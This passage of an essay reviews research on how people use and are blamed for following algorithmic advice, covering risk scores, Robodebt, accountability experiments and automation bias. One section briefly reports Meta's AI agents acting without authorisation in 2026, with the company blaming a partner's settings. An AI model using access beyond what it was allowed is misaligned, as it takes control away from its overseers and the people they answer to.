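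None of these participants had done anything wrong, and they risked nothing by accepting 56% of the responsibility for a loan they never processed. A real loan officer facing dismissal might answer differently. Dong and Bocian suspect that real stakes would make people favour themselves more. When Kirchkamp and Strobel's participants divided real money, they felt about equally responsible with a computer partner and a human one, which doesn't fit either a strong urge or a strong reluctance to blame the machine.

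### Which teacher loses her job

The second idea, selective adherence, concerns how people use advice before anything has gone wrong. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022) tested it in three survey experiments in the Netherlands, reported in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*. Participants acted as members of a school board that had hired three teachers for a trial year and could keep only two. For each teacher, they saw a short written evaluation from the personnel office and a score from 1 to 10 that predicted future performance. Some participants read that an algorithm had produced the scores, and others that human consultants had. All of them read that the scores were 95% accurate.

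The teacher with the lowest score never had the most negative written evaluation, so participants had to decide which to believe. Most ignored the score. In the first experiment, with 605 people, 11.5% dismissed the lowest-scoring teacher when the score came from an algorithm and 11.9% when it came from consultants. In the second, with 904 people, the figures were 10.8% and 9.5%. Neither difference was significant, so people did not defer to an algorithm more than to a human expert.

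However, this is weak evidence about a busy reviewer. Participants had one decision to make and saw the conflicting evaluation in a table beside the score. The reviewer has thirty-nine other files and has to open a chart to find any conflict.

In the second experiment, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc also varied the surname of the lowest-scoring teacher. Half of the participants saw a typical Dutch surname, and the rest saw El Amrani, a common surname among Dutch people of Moroccan descent. The third experiment repeated this with 1,345 civil servants. The table shows how many participants of Dutch descent dismissed her.

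| Participants | Source of the score | Dutch surname | Moroccan surname |
|---|---|---|---|
| 792 citizens, March 2020 | Algorithm | 10.6% | 11.6% |
| | Human consultants | 6.2% | 12.9% |
| | Both together | 8.6% | 12.3% |
| 1,203 civil servants, February 2021 | Algorithm | 5.9% | 2.7% |
| | Human consultants | 10.7% | 7.1% |
| | Both together | 8.3% | 5.0% |

Selective adherence therefore appeared once, among citizens, when the researchers combined both sources of advice. The result was significant only on a one-sided test (p = 0.042), which looks for a difference in one direction. The researchers had registered the predicted direction beforehand, so the test is defensible, but the result rests on roughly 47 dismissals in one group and 35 in the other.

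Most of the difference came from people advised by consultants. Among those advised by an algorithm, the difference was one percentage point, or about two people. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc found no sign that an algorithm made the bias worse, though they had expected it to, because its apparent neutrality could make people feel free to act on a prejudice. The experiment was too small to show that the algorithm reduced the bias.

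Civil servants showed the reverse pattern, dismissing the teacher with the Moroccan name less often. They also followed the algorithm less than the consultants did, by 4.8% to 8.6%. The government had resigned a few weeks earlier over the childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authorities wrongly accused thousands of families of fraud. An algorithm that used nationality as a criterion had helped select those families. A third of the civil servants mentioned the scandal when asked for an example of a public body using algorithms.

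Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think the scandal had made these officials more alert to discrimination. They consider it plausible, but less likely, that the officials wanted to look unprejudiced because the survey invitation came from a panel with links to the government. The two explanations predict different behaviour in the officials' actual work, but the experiment's results fit both.

### Risk scores and race

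American experiments with risk scores give clearer signs of selective use. Green and Chen (2019), in *Disparate Interactions*, asked 554 members of the public to read about 25 defendants each and estimate how likely each one was to be rearrested or miss court if released before trial. Some also saw the prediction of a risk model. To measure how far it swayed people, Green and Chen compared the average estimates for each defendant:

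influence = (t − c) / (r − c)

Here *c* is the average estimate of people who did not see the score, *t* is the average estimate of those who did, and *r* is the score. If people estimate 40% on their own, the score is 60%, and people who see it estimate 52%, the score's influence is 0.6.

When the score was lower than people's own estimates, it had about the same influence for Black and white defendants (0.61 and 0.60). When it was higher, its influence was 0.68 for Black defendants and 0.54 for white defendants. People were thus more willing to accept a score higher than their own estimate when the defendant was Black. They also went above the score in 30.0% of their predictions about Black defendants, compared with 22.0% for white defendants.

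The effect on the estimates was modest. A higher score raised the average estimate by 7.5 percentage points for Black defendants and 6.3 for white defendants, but this difference was not statistically significant when the researchers averaged by defendant. Race also no longer predicted departures from the score once the researchers accounted for factors such as previous arrests. The score already included criminal record, so participants seem to have counted it twice, and Black defendants in the sample had longer records on average.

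Motivated reasoning isn't needed to explain these results, because an honest but mistaken belief about who is dangerous would produce them too. Green and Chen paid participants more for accurate predictions, and none had an earlier decision to defend. According to *Unexpected Consequences of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, a NeurIPS summary of a talk on their bail and lending experiments, seeing a risk assessment also made participants more averse to risk. A score can therefore affect how much weight people give to a danger as well as how likely they think it is.

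### Judges with other aims

Real judges also use scores selectively, sometimes for reasons they could defend in public. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) studied Virginia, where courts began using a risk score in the early 2000s when sentencing people for nonviolent felonies. A low score led to a recommendation to keep the offender out of jail or prison, but the judge still chose the sentence.

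The score affected sentences. Offenders just below the cutoff for the recommendation were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison than those just above it, though the two groups were almost equally risky. Yet judges still jailed more than half of those with the recommendation.

Judges departed from the score most consistently for young defendants, who scored high because youth is one of the best predictors of reoffending. In a simulation, full compliance with the score raised young defendants' chance of incarceration by 15 percentage points relative to older defendants, but the actual increase was 4 points. Judges have long treated youth as a reason for leniency because they consider young people less to blame, and they continued to do so.

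The bail study by Kleinberg and colleagues counted many releases of high-risk defendants as errors. Stevenson and Doleac argue that some apparent prediction errors are really decisions to pursue another goal, so some of those releases may not have been mistakes. At the insurer, a reviewer who overrides the forecast for every patient who lives alone could also be pursuing another goal, and an auditor would have to ask her why she does it before calling it bias.

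Across Virginia, there was no evidence that the score changed racial disparities, although the data could not rule out a moderate increase. Disparities grew in the courts where the score had the most influence, partly because Black defendants had higher scores and partly because judges were more lenient to white defendants with high scores than to Black defendants with the same scores. In the published version of the study, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) report no detectable gain in public safety or reduction in incarceration.

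### Professionals and a discriminatory adviser

*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), a study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, tested whether people who oversee an algorithm resist it when it discriminates. About 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from either a generic AI that discriminated or one programmed to be fair.

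The professionals were equally likely to follow the fair system and the discriminatory one, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. With the fair system, their choices were less biased by gender but still reflected their own prejudices. They both failed to notice which system was worse, as in automation bias, and introduced their own biases when they departed from its advice.

In interviews afterwards, participants said they put their company's interests ahead of fairness. They may have been protecting their standing as loyal employees, or just doing what they thought the job required. Requiring them to watch for discrimination would not be enough if they see hiring the company's preferred kind of candidate as their duty.

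### Robodebt

None of these studies put participants' reputations at risk. Australia's Robodebt scheme shows what officials did when they had reputations to protect. A Royal Commission with powers to demand documents and question witnesses under oath published its report on the scheme in July 2023.

From 2015 to 2019 the government used the scheme to look for people who had been overpaid welfare benefits. A computer compared the annual income in tax office records with the income people had reported each fortnight. If the figures didn't match and the person couldn't explain why, the system often divided the annual income evenly across the fortnights and calculated a debt from that average.

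Suppose a woman earns A$26,000 between July, when the Australian tax year begins, and December, then loses her job and correctly claims benefits until the end of June. Averaging spreads her income over the whole year at A$1,000 a fortnight, so she appears to have been working while on benefits. She then has to find old payslips to prove she wasn't. A Federal Court judge later put the debts unlawfully claimed from about 433,000 people at A$1.76 billion or more.

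The Department of Human Services ran the scheme, and the Department of Social Services was responsible for the policy and the law behind it. The commission's report traces what officials knew and what they did next.

| When | What officials learned | What they did or said |
|---|---|---|
| December 2014 | Lawyers at Social Services advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law | Human Services went on developing the plan |
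| February 2015 | A briefing told the minister, Scott Morrison, that the plan would need new legislation | The proposal that went to cabinet ministers soon afterwards said it would not, and left out averaging |
| Early 2017 | The press reported false debts, and a tribunal member, Terry Carney, ruled that an average could not prove a debt | Ministers said that the system was working, and Human Services did not appeal against the ruling |
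| August 2018 | A law firm's draft advice found no proper legal basis for averaging | Social Services left the advice as a draft, and the scheme continued |
| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General advised that the practice was unlawful | The government stopped relying on averages alone in November |

The commission's findings suggest that several of these people acted in different ways, not all of which were motivated reasoning. It found that Kathryn Campbell, the head of Human Services, knew the cabinet proposal was misleading and stayed silent because she knew that the minister wanted the plan and that the savings depended on averaging. She had said it was an oversight. If the commission is right, she understood the problem and was not deceiving herself.

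The commission's finding about Morrison describes something closer to wilful ignorance. He had read that the plan needed legislation, then took a proposal to cabinet that said it didn't. The commission found that he allowed cabinet to be misled because he failed to ask why. Morrison rejected this finding. Leaving the legal advice in draft also resembles leaving the folder unopened in the laboratory, except that the department had already seen the advice. As long as it remained a draft, officials could treat the question as unsettled.

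Stuart Robert, a later minister, had told the public that nearly all of the debts were correct. He testified to the commission that he had privately had serious doubts, but that a cabinet minister has to support the government's policy. The commission replied that he had gone well beyond supporting a policy, because he had quoted figures that he knew could not be right. By his own account he was being loyal, so it would have been a mistake to read his public statements as sincere self-deception.

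Some evidence also suggests that distance matters. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer who worked on individual cases, wrote to Campbell in 2017 to warn that the department was raising debts people did not owe. She could see the payslips, while senior officials saw totals and projected savings. But many of her colleagues saw the same files, and her warning doesn't show how they felt.

The commission had evidence that experimenters lack, such as dated emails and drafts, so it could establish that a warning reached someone before he made a statement. It still had to infer why he made the statement from witnesses who were recalling events several years old and had reputations to protect. It also studied only a scheme that failed. A better test of whether the promise of savings led officials to discount the legal advice would compare them with officials who got similar advice about a plan that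 promised no savings.

### When a company explains an incident

When Meta's AI agents acted without authorisation in 2026, the company referred to a partner's misconfiguration. Robodebt's ministers had insisted that the system was working, whereas Meta acknowledged that something had gone wrong but placed the cause in another organisation.

Such an explanation can be true but incomplete. If the partner's settings gave an agent access it should not have had, engineers can check this by correcting the settings and seeing whether the agent behaves differently. But the developer may have chosen the partner, failed to test the settings, or built an agent that uses whatever access it finds. If the developer used the partner's mistake to avoid asking about its own, Bandura would call that displacement of responsibility.

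The wording of a statement can't show whether a company sincerely blames its partner or knows the blame is misplaced. Lawyers and press officers usually help write such statements, often with lawsuits in mind, so a statement may not reflect what any engineer or executive believes.

Records from before the statement would help more. If engineers had warned about the settings a month earlier, the company could not claim that the partner's error took it by surprise. The company's explanations of its successes would also help. Dong and Bocian's participants gave themselves more credit than others for a fair split, whether or not the AI had advised one. A developer that says "our agents" when they do well and "our partner's configuration" when they do not follows a similar pattern, although marketing could explain that wording without any self-deception.

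## Does following an algorithm protect the decision-maker from blame?

Blaming a partner or a forecast works as a defence only if other people accept it. Accountability also depends on other people, because it changes conduct through what people expect an audience to punish. If the insurer's reviewer expects less blame for a wrong decision that followed the forecast, she has a reason to follow it even when she thinks it is wrong. She can have this reason without deceiving herself about the patient or feeling distant from the patient.

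The law professor Harry Surden has described the same incentive for judges. If a judge releases a defendant with a high risk score and he commits another crime, critics can point out that she ignored the score in the record, whereas a judge who follows the score can cite it to defend her decision.

### A reviewer who minds only blame and effort

Suppose a reviewer cares about nothing except blame and effort. She follows the forecast when

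(chance of error if following × blame for it) + effort of following < (chance of error if overriding × blame for it) + effort of overriding

Suppose that in some kind of case, following the forecast is wrong 20% of the time and overriding it is wrong 10% of the time. (These don't add up to 100% because sometimes either decision would be acceptable.) The decision-maker expects 1 unit of blame for wrongly following the forecast and 3 units for wrongly overriding it. Her expected blame is therefore 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 for following and 0.1 × 3 = 0.3 for overriding. If both take the same effort, she follows the forecast, even though following is wrong twice as often as overriding.

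If following the algorithm and overriding it take equal effort, she chooses the worse option whenever the ratio of blame (here 3 to 1) exceeds the ratio of errors (here 2 to 1). She would override if she expected less than 2 units of blame for a mistaken override.

There is some evidence that judges expect algorithms to protect them from blame. *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers* (Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy, 2024) cites Albright's study of bail in Kentucky, where a lenient recommendation made a lenient decision about 50% more likely in borderline cases. Albright suggests that judges expected part of the blame to fall on the recommendation if a decision turned out badly. But they may also have followed the recommendation because they thought it was informative.

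### Handing the task over

In the experiment by Feier and colleagues, 149 people at a German university each solved ten picture puzzles. They then chose whether a stranger's bonus would depend on their own answers or on a substitute's. For some the substitute was another participant, and for the rest it was an algorithm that made as many mistakes as the participants. The stranger got the bonus if one randomly chosen answer was correct. The stranger could also raise or cut the chooser's pay by up to 40 units (€4). The table shows the average change in pay.

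| Result for the stranger | Whose answers counted | Substitute was a person | Substitute was an algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonus | The chooser's | +20.28 | +23.78 |
| Bonus | The substitute's | +20.94 | +27.00 |
| No bonus | The chooser's | +7.29 | +8.53 |
| No bonus | The substitute's | +8.26 | +12.96 |

Strangers gave choosers 4.4 units more when the algorithm failed than when the choosers failed themselves (p = 0.041), but only 1 unit more when a human substitute failed, which was not significant. Strangers rewarded choosers on average even when they got no bonus, so "punishment" here mostly means a smaller reward.

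Feier and colleagues' conclusion that a machine shields the delegator better than a person does is less certain than it looks, because they tested each group separately and did not test whether 4.4 was significantly more than 1. People who delegated to the algorithm also received 3.2 units more when it succeeded, though this difference was not significant. Some of the apparent forgiveness may therefore have been approval of using the algorithm, whatever the outcome.

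The choosers did not exploit this leniency, which could affect their choices only if they expected it. About 56% delegated to the algorithm and 46% to a person, again not a significant difference. People mainly delegated when they thought they had done badly on the puzzles.

### Advice to be selfish

A reviewer usually receives a recommendation and makes the decision herself. Leib, Köbis and Soraperra (2025), in *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?*, studied this arrangement with real money. Decision-makers could keep 100 points, or keep 60 and give 40 to a charity. Some first read advice written by a person or GPT-4, recommending one of these options.

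A representative sample of 633 Americans then judged these choices. They could spend up to 20 of their own points on punishment, and each point took 3 from the decision-maker. They spent the following amounts to punish people who had kept everything.

| Advice the decision-maker had received | From AI | From a person |
|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | 4.33 | 4.35 |
| Share | 6.03 | 6.21 |

They spent 5.41 points on people who had kept everything without any advice. Following selfish advice therefore reduced the punishment by about a fifth, and ignoring advice to share increased it by about 13%. Whether the advice came from AI or a person made no detectable difference, although Leib and colleagues had expected human advice to be the better excuse.

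When asked to divide responsibility for selfish advice that the decision-maker followed, the same people did assign a larger share to a human adviser (37.8%) than to an AI adviser (35.7%). This difference may have been too small for anyone to pay to act on it. People could punish only the decision-maker, which may also have drawn their attention away from the adviser.

Decision-makers who made a selfish choice against advice received about 1.4 times as much punishment as those who made one by following advice. In the model, the reviewer would follow the forecast only if it were wrong less than 1.4 times as often as she is. It is wrong twice as often, so the extra punishment is not enough to make her follow it.

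But the experiment measured punishment for selfishness, and someone who keeps the money after reading a plea to share knows he is being selfish. A reviewer who overrides a forecast and gets it wrong may only have been trying to help, so people might punish her less. They might still punish her somewhat, since people who shared after reading advice to be selfish received slightly more punishment than people who shared after reading advice to share.

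### A judge, a risk score and a death

Ozer and colleagues studied blame for an honest mistake. In their story, a judge gives probation to a man with repeated convictions for drunk driving, who then drives drunk again and kills a pedestrian. The first study pooled two representative samples of Americans, totaling 2,765 people, and varied the advice the judge received. The table shows how much more people blamed the judge when she had advice than when she decided without it, on a scale converted to run from 0 to 100.

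| Who advised the judge | Advised probation, so she followed | Advised prison, so she overrode |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | +9 | About +6 |
| Probation officer | Between +5.3 and +9 | Between +5.3 and +9 |
| Both | +5.3 | Between +5.3 and +9 |

When the judge followed the algorithm, people blamed the algorithm as well, but they did not blame her any less, which fits Elish's idea of the moral crumple zone. They also did not blame her significantly more for overriding the algorithm than for overriding the probation officer.

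The increases were small, and the story was worded somewhat differently when the judge had no adviser. A second study of 1,423 people compared only the algorithm conditions with the judge deciding alone and found no significant differences. The most cautious reading is that the algorithm made little difference to blame in either direction, which still contradicts the prediction that following it would be safer.

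The model predicts that a reviewer who expects equal blame for both kinds of mistake will override the forecast, because her expected blame is 0.1 for overriding and 0.2 for following. But if overriding also requires a written explanation, and she finds that burden equivalent to 0.15 units of blame, the total for overriding rises to 0.25 and she goes back to following the forecast.

Blame also varied by audience. In the second study, when the judge overrode the algorithm, people with the most trust in experts blamed her about 33% more than people with the least trust. A reviewer whose medical director has great faith in the model may therefore face more blame for an override than the public's average response suggests.

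Many participants thought the judge should have relied more on her own judgment, and one explained that judges "hold the office". Ozer and colleagues estimate that this view accounted for about two thirds of the extra blame for following the algorithm. They treat the estimate with caution because other causes could distort it, and the extra blame was not statistically significant in that study. Still, this view may explain why advice helped the players in the investment game but not the judge, since nobody had appointed the players to use their judgment.

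### Mistakes that nobody sees

The experiment tests only part of Surden's argument, because the judge releases the defendant in every version. A judge who sees a high score has to choose between releasing him and jailing him. The public will find out if she releases him and he kills someone, but if she jails him unnecessarily, nobody will learn that he would have stayed sober.

The model should therefore use the chance that an error occurs and is discovered. Suppose people would blame the judge equally for either mistake, but discover only one wrongful imprisonment in ten. With the earlier error rates, her expected blame for following a high score is 0.2 × 0.1 × 1 = 0.02, compared with 0.1 for overriding it. Following the score can therefore reduce her expected blame even if people don't blame her any less for a mistake she made by following it.

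At the insurer, the patient is most likely to expose a wrongful refusal, by appealing. The reviewer's risk of blame therefore depends partly on whether patients accept a refusal from an algorithm.

*For Me or Against Me?* (Choi and Chao, 2024) reports six experiments on reactions to such news, with 2,794 people in total. In the first, 177 students at a university in Asia imagined a dispute with another intern over credit for a project, settled by either a human resources manager or an AI system. Students who lost rated the AI 0.72 points fairer than the manager on a seven-point scale. Students who won rated the two about the same. Among 421 Americans who imagined a dispute over a bonus, those who lost rated the AI 0.53 points fairer.

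In two further experiments, participants imagined that they had crashed a company vehicle while speeding. The AI seemed fairer, and its decision therefore more acceptable, only when the company fired them, not when it suspended them for three months or let them off.

In one experiment with a real setback, researchers told 218 students that they had done badly in a practice task and had to complete five extra rounds. Students who thought an AI had judged them considered the decision fairer than those who thought a research assistant had. Students who considered it fairer also did better in the final round. Choi and Chao think AI seems fair because people see it as unemotional.

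In a summary for managers, Chao and Choi write that people are "far less inclined to question or appeal" a negative decision by AI. The experiments support this only indirectly. Participants rated how acceptable a decision was, or worked on a task after it, but none had the chance to appeal. A patient who rates a refusal as fairly made may still appeal because she needs the care.

Other research has found less favourable views of AI. *Teacher or Artificial Intelligence?*, a study of school pupils, describes an earlier experiment in which people rated AI decisions as less fair and harder to understand than human ones. It also describes students who lost confidence in their grades when they learned that AI had marked their work. In Choi and Chao's final experiment, reminding people that AI can reproduce human biases removed AI's advantage, which suggests that attitudes can change quickly.

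If patients do accept bad news more readily from AI, the insurer could reduce complaints by writing "our system has determined" at the top of its letters. Suppose patients appeal one wrongful refusal in five when the letter names a reviewer, and one in ten when it names the system. Naming the system would then halve the chance that anyone discovers the reviewer's mistake, even if the public blamed her just as much for each mistake it discovered. Chao and Choi warn companies against using this effect to push people into accepting unfair outcomes, and recommend formal appeals and human review.

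### Explanations and excuses

An explanation might also redirect blame. Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2022), in *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms*, argue that when a system gives reasons for its decisions, it can seem to act on those reasons, and so people can see it as something to blame. This would obscure its designers' role. Explanations might also shift responsibility onto the affected person. For example, a bank might tell an applicant that it would have approved her loan if she had earned $5,000 more, implying that she controls her salary. Designers control these explanations, so they could use them to scapegoat the system or the applicant.

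The first study in *Blaming Humans and Machines* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2023) did not support part of this argument. The 209 participants read about an AI system that rejected a woman for a programming job. The system gave no reason, cited her lack of experience, or cited her being a woman. Citing her lack of experience did not change how much people blamed the system, its developer or the company that used it. The sexist reason increased blame for the developer and the company, but not for the system.

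In the second study, 406 people judged a case in which a hospital's system decided that a woman with symptoms of a heart attack was not urgent. After eight hours, she either saw a doctor and got medicine or died. Her death increased blame for everyone, especially the hospital. A sexist reason for the system's decision affected blame for the developer most. Lima and colleagues suggest that people were responding to what each party controlled, since the developer can change the system's reasons, while the hospital decides whether to use the system.

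Participants also explained how much they had blamed the system. Some said the machine should not be blamed because people had programmed it and chosen to use it. About 44% of participants in the first study and 37% in the second mentioned the developer or user, and they blamed the system less than the others did. A third study was designed to test whether people blame a system more when it seems more autonomous, but the manipulation did not change how autonomous it seemed. Across the three studies, how much people blamed the machine depended much less on what it had done than on whether they thought it made sense to blame a machine.

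People who blamed the machine did not necessarily excuse the humans. In the job study, participants who didn't mention the developer or the company when explaining their answers blamed the system more than other participants did, but blamed the developer and the company about as much. This matches the result for the judge. When people can blame each party separately, they can blame one more without blaming another less.

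### When following is safe

The reviewer's manager usually judges her decisions before the public does. The manager counts overrides and may penalise her for exceeding the quota, even if every override was right. This penalty does not depend on the chance of error, so the model treats it like effort. If the penalty is 0.5 units, the total for overriding is 0.1 + 0.5 = 0.6, compared with 0.2 for following. Following is then the safer choice for her within the insurer, regardless of how the public would judge it.

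Following an algorithm is safe for the decision-maker when mistakes stay hidden, as when a judge jails someone unnecessarily or a confused patient never appeals. An algorithm's advice gives some protection when it recommended the act that people object to, but the evidence comes from a money game, in which a human adviser's advice gave just as much protection. Once a serious mistake becomes public, having followed the algorithm gives little protection to someone whose job is to exercise judgment. A reviewer who follows the forecast may therefore avoid blame for years and then be blamed when a patient dies.

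The executive's position is harder to judge. Participants in the hospital study blamed the hospital heavily, but nobody in the story had reviewed the system's decision. Researchers could add to the story a doctor who signed the decision, and test whether participants then blame the hospital less, as Green and Elish would expect.

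## Does having to justify a decision improve it?

A rule that makes a reviewer justify her decisions may lead her to follow the forecast to protect herself. It may also lead her to read the chart more closely, because she will need something to say about the patient if she has to explain a refusal.

Having to justify her decisions might also change how much she relies on the forecast, or only what she writes in her notes, without improving the decisions. She may rely on the model less but serve patients no better, because she rejects sound forecasts along with wrong ones. Or she may write longer notes and still refuse the same patients as before.

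### Agreeing, thinking ahead and digging in

The psychologist Philip Tetlock has studied accountability since the early 1980s. In his model, he assumes that people want the approval of those they answer to and prefer not to think harder than they need to. If they know what their audience thinks and have not yet taken a position, they tend to adopt the audience's view. If they don't know what the audience thinks, they try to anticipate objections, which Tetlock calls *preemptive self-criticism*. If they have already committed themselves, they put most of their effort into finding reasons they were right, which he calls *defensive bolstering*.

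Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989), in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, tested the model with 325 people, who gave their opinions on affirmative action quotas, university tuition fees, a nuclear weapons freeze and capital punishment. The researchers told some of them that their answers would be confidential, and the rest that they would have to justify their opinions to another participant in a recorded conversation. Some of this second group learned nothing about the other participant, while others learned that he or she was consistently liberal or conservative. About half of all the participants wrote down their thoughts on each issue before marking their position on a scale, and the others did so afterwards.

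Scorers then rated the thoughts for complexity from 1 to 7. A score of 1 meant the person saw only one side. Someone who wanted to execute the worst murderers but worried about executing an innocent person would score 3. To score 5, a person had to connect such considerations, for example by saying when one should outweigh the other.

| Whom participants expected to answer to | Thoughts written before taking a position | Thoughts written after taking a position |
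|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1.56 | 1.64 |
| Someone whose views they didn't know | 2.05 | 1.39 |
| A liberal | 1.66 | 1.32 |
| A conservative | 1.76 | 1.47 |

Accountability made people's thinking clearly more complex only when they didn't know the listener's views and had not yet taken a position. Once they had taken a position, accountability made their thinking more one-sided. Taking a position did not have this effect on people who were not accountable to anyone.

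The participants also adjusted their opinions to suit the listener. On a seven-point scale where higher scores were more liberal, people who wrote their thoughts first averaged 5.49 if they expected a liberal listener, 4.37 if they expected a conservative and 4.80 if they expected nobody. People who marked their position before writing hardly shifted, which suggests that the others had shifted by imagining how the listener saw the issue, not almost automatically, as Tetlock and colleagues had thought possible. The insurer's reviewer might come to believe in short stays in the same way, by rehearsing what her medical director would say, and never feel that she had given in.

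She might also agree only while the director is watching. Interviewed in *The Tricky Psychology of Holding Government Accountable* (Beck, 2017), Tetlock describes "elastic-band shifts", in which people return to their old views once the audience has gone. The insurer could test for this by checking whether her refusals change when a new director arrives.

The experiment measured how people thought, but not whether they were right, since capital punishment has no agreed answer. A reviewer could weigh five considerations and still make the wrong decision, such as sending home a patient who can't stand. The gain was also small. Even the highest average, 2.05, is well short of the score for someone who sees two sides of an issue.

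The timing result matters for how the insurer designs its forms. If the reviewer has to click "refuse" before a box opens for her reasons, she writes them after committing herself. In the experiment, the most one-sided thoughts came from people who wrote after taking a position and expected to talk to a liberal. Most participants leaned liberal, so many of them were preparing to defend a view to someone who already shared it. A reviewer who explains a refusal to a manager who wants refusals is in much the same position.

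### An audience that makes people think

In their 1999 review of this research, Lerner and Tetlock set out the conditions under which accountability is most likely to make people think hard and critically about their own judgment. The table compares these conditions with those of the invented insurer's reviewer, who signs off forecasts for her manager.

| Condition | The reviewer's sign-off |
|---|---|
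| People learn that they will have to explain themselves before they form an opinion | She knows this, but she sees the forecast before she has an opinion of her own |
| They do not know the audience's views | The quota tells her what the manager wants |
| The audience cares about accuracy | The manager cares about the number of overrides |
| The audience asks how they decided, not just what they decided | The manager counts decisions |
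| The audience is well informed | The manager has not read the chart |
| The audience has a legitimate reason to ask | It does; the manager runs the department |

Only the last condition clearly holds, so the model predicts that the reviewer will agree with the forecast because she knows this is the acceptable answer. If the patient appeals, she will have a past decision to defend, and the model predicts that she will stick to it.

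These conditions may be hard to meet in any workplace. Wilkins (2019), in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, points out that people in many real situations answer to managers or voters whose views they know. *Do the Right Thing* describes an experiment in which account, research and creative staff from several advertising agencies took part in a simulated meeting about an advertisement. Accountability could lead them to emphasise whatever was acceptable to the people they answered to, rather than the most accurate information.

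The insurer could instead have its reviewers justify their decisions to a physician from outside the company. She could pick files at random, read the charts without seeing the forecasts, and question the reviewers without revealing how long she thinks patients should stay. The reviewers would also have to respect her. Beck quotes a warning from Tetlock's work that people who regard an audience as illegitimate may assert their views more strongly or stop trying. A reviewer who thought the outside physician was paid to find fault might do either.

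Even accountability to a good audience can have bad effects. Tetlock and Mellers (2011), in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, cite experiments in which accountability made people take contrary evidence more seriously and judge probabilities better, but also experiments in which it made them more averse to risk and more easily distracted by barely relevant information. For example, a reviewer who felt she had to account for everything in the chart might give weight to an old shoulder injury that has nothing to do with the patient's hip.

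Tetlock and Mellers add that accountability cannot reduce errors overall unless it gives people better information or makes them use it better. Otherwise it changes only how much evidence they require before acting, and therefore which errors they make. Suppose the insurer's model makes 1,000 forecasts, 200 too short and 800 sound. A reviewer corrects 31% of the short ones and wrongly extends 2% of the sound ones. After an auditor complains about early discharges, she corrects 69% of the short ones and wrongly extends 16% of the sound ones.

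| | Patients who get too few days | Patients who get more days than they need | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the complaint | 138 | 16 | 154 |
| After the complaint | 62 | 128 | 190 |

Her sensitivity, the *d′* of signal detection theory, is about 1.5 in both rows, so she is no better at telling wrong forecasts from right ones. The insurer might still prefer the second row, because sending patients home too soon usually does more harm than keeping them a few extra days. But if it measured success by the number of overrides, it would wrongly conclude that she had become more skilled because she had become more cautious.

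### Answering for the method or for the result

Lerner and Tetlock's conditions favour process accountability over outcome accountability. In early experiments, people judged better when they had to answer for their method, but not when they had to answer for the result. *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, a chapter on how managers should evaluate employees, reviews the experimental evidence for process accountability but notes gaps in that research.

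Results are a poor guide to effort when luck plays a large part. Tetlock and Mellers use a simple model from economics:

y = a + e

Here *y* is the value of a person's work, *a* is the effort she puts in, and *e* is everything outside her control. An employer who rewards or punishes her for *y* is partly doing so for *e*. Suppose a careful reviewer and a careless one each refuse 200 patients a month. On average, 10% of the careful reviewer's patients return to hospital within a month, compared with 12% of the careless reviewer's. By chance, the careless reviewer would have the lower rate in about one month in four.

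People can also manipulate results. Tetlock and Mellers describe managers at the food company Heinz who received bonuses only if their division's earnings rose every year. They kept earnings rising by changing the timing of shipments and paying in advance for services, at a cost to the company as a whole. If the director judged a reviewer by hospital readmissions, the reviewer might grant extra days to anyone who looked frail, whether or not those days would help.

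But people can manipulate a process too. Tetlock and Mellers report the worry that it will become a ritual, and that staff will focus on convincing superiors that they are rigorous. A reviewer could open every chart for the required three minutes and learn nothing. Judging results also protects dissenters. A reviewer who kept overriding a popular model would look careless under a process built around that model, until the results showed that she was right.

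Later evidence gave more support to judging people by their results. A ten-month forecasting tournament randomly assigned more than a thousand people to answer for their method, their accuracy, both or neither. People who answered for their accuracy made better forecasts than people who answered for their method, and the gap grew over time. People who answered for their method were better at sharing what they knew, which helped others to forecast well. People who answered for both forecast more accurately than those who answered only for their method, and shared their knowledge better than those who answered only for their accuracy.

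The forecasters could see which events happened and adjust. The insurer's reviewer rarely hears about a patient again, so she could not learn from her results even if the director judged her by them. Seeded files would give her that feedback, and it would depend much less on luck. The director could judge her by her accuracy on the seeded files and by her reasoning on the rest.

### When the aid is wrong

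Much of this research concerns opinions and forecasts that people formed without a computer's advice. An automated aid gives people an answer before they start to form their own.

*Automation*, a report for NASA by Skitka, describes a simulated flying task in which 80 students had to respond to 100 events. Half had a monitoring aid that alerted them to events and gave instructions for responding. The researchers told these students that the aid was sometimes wrong but that their instruments were always right. The aid gave no alert for six events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these, compared with 0.18 for students without it. The aid also gave six wrong instructions, and students followed an average of 3.92 of them, although the instruments showed they were wrong. Even so, students with the aid responded correctly to more events overall (88.7, compared with 83.7).

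In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that students who had to answer for their overall performance, or for the accuracy of their decisions, missed fewer events and followed fewer wrong instructions than students who did not. This is the most direct evidence that accountability can improve decisions made with an automated aid. But the insurer's reviewer answers for her speed and her override count rather than for doing the task well.

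The result did not carry over to professionals. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998) had airline pilots fly simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed. Making pilots accountable had no significant effect on their performance. But pilots who said they felt accountable, whatever the researchers had told them, were more likely to check the automation against other instruments and made fewer errors. *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias* (Burdick, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) also reported less automation bias among people who saw themselves as accountable.

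The correlation between felt accountability and checking does not show that feeling accountable made pilots check more, because conscientious pilots may both feel more accountable and check more. Professionals may also already feel accountable because of their training and licence, so that a researcher's instruction adds little. If so, a physician who reviews refusals would probably respond more like the pilots than the students. An insurer that wanted her to check more might do better to give her more time than to remind her of her duty.

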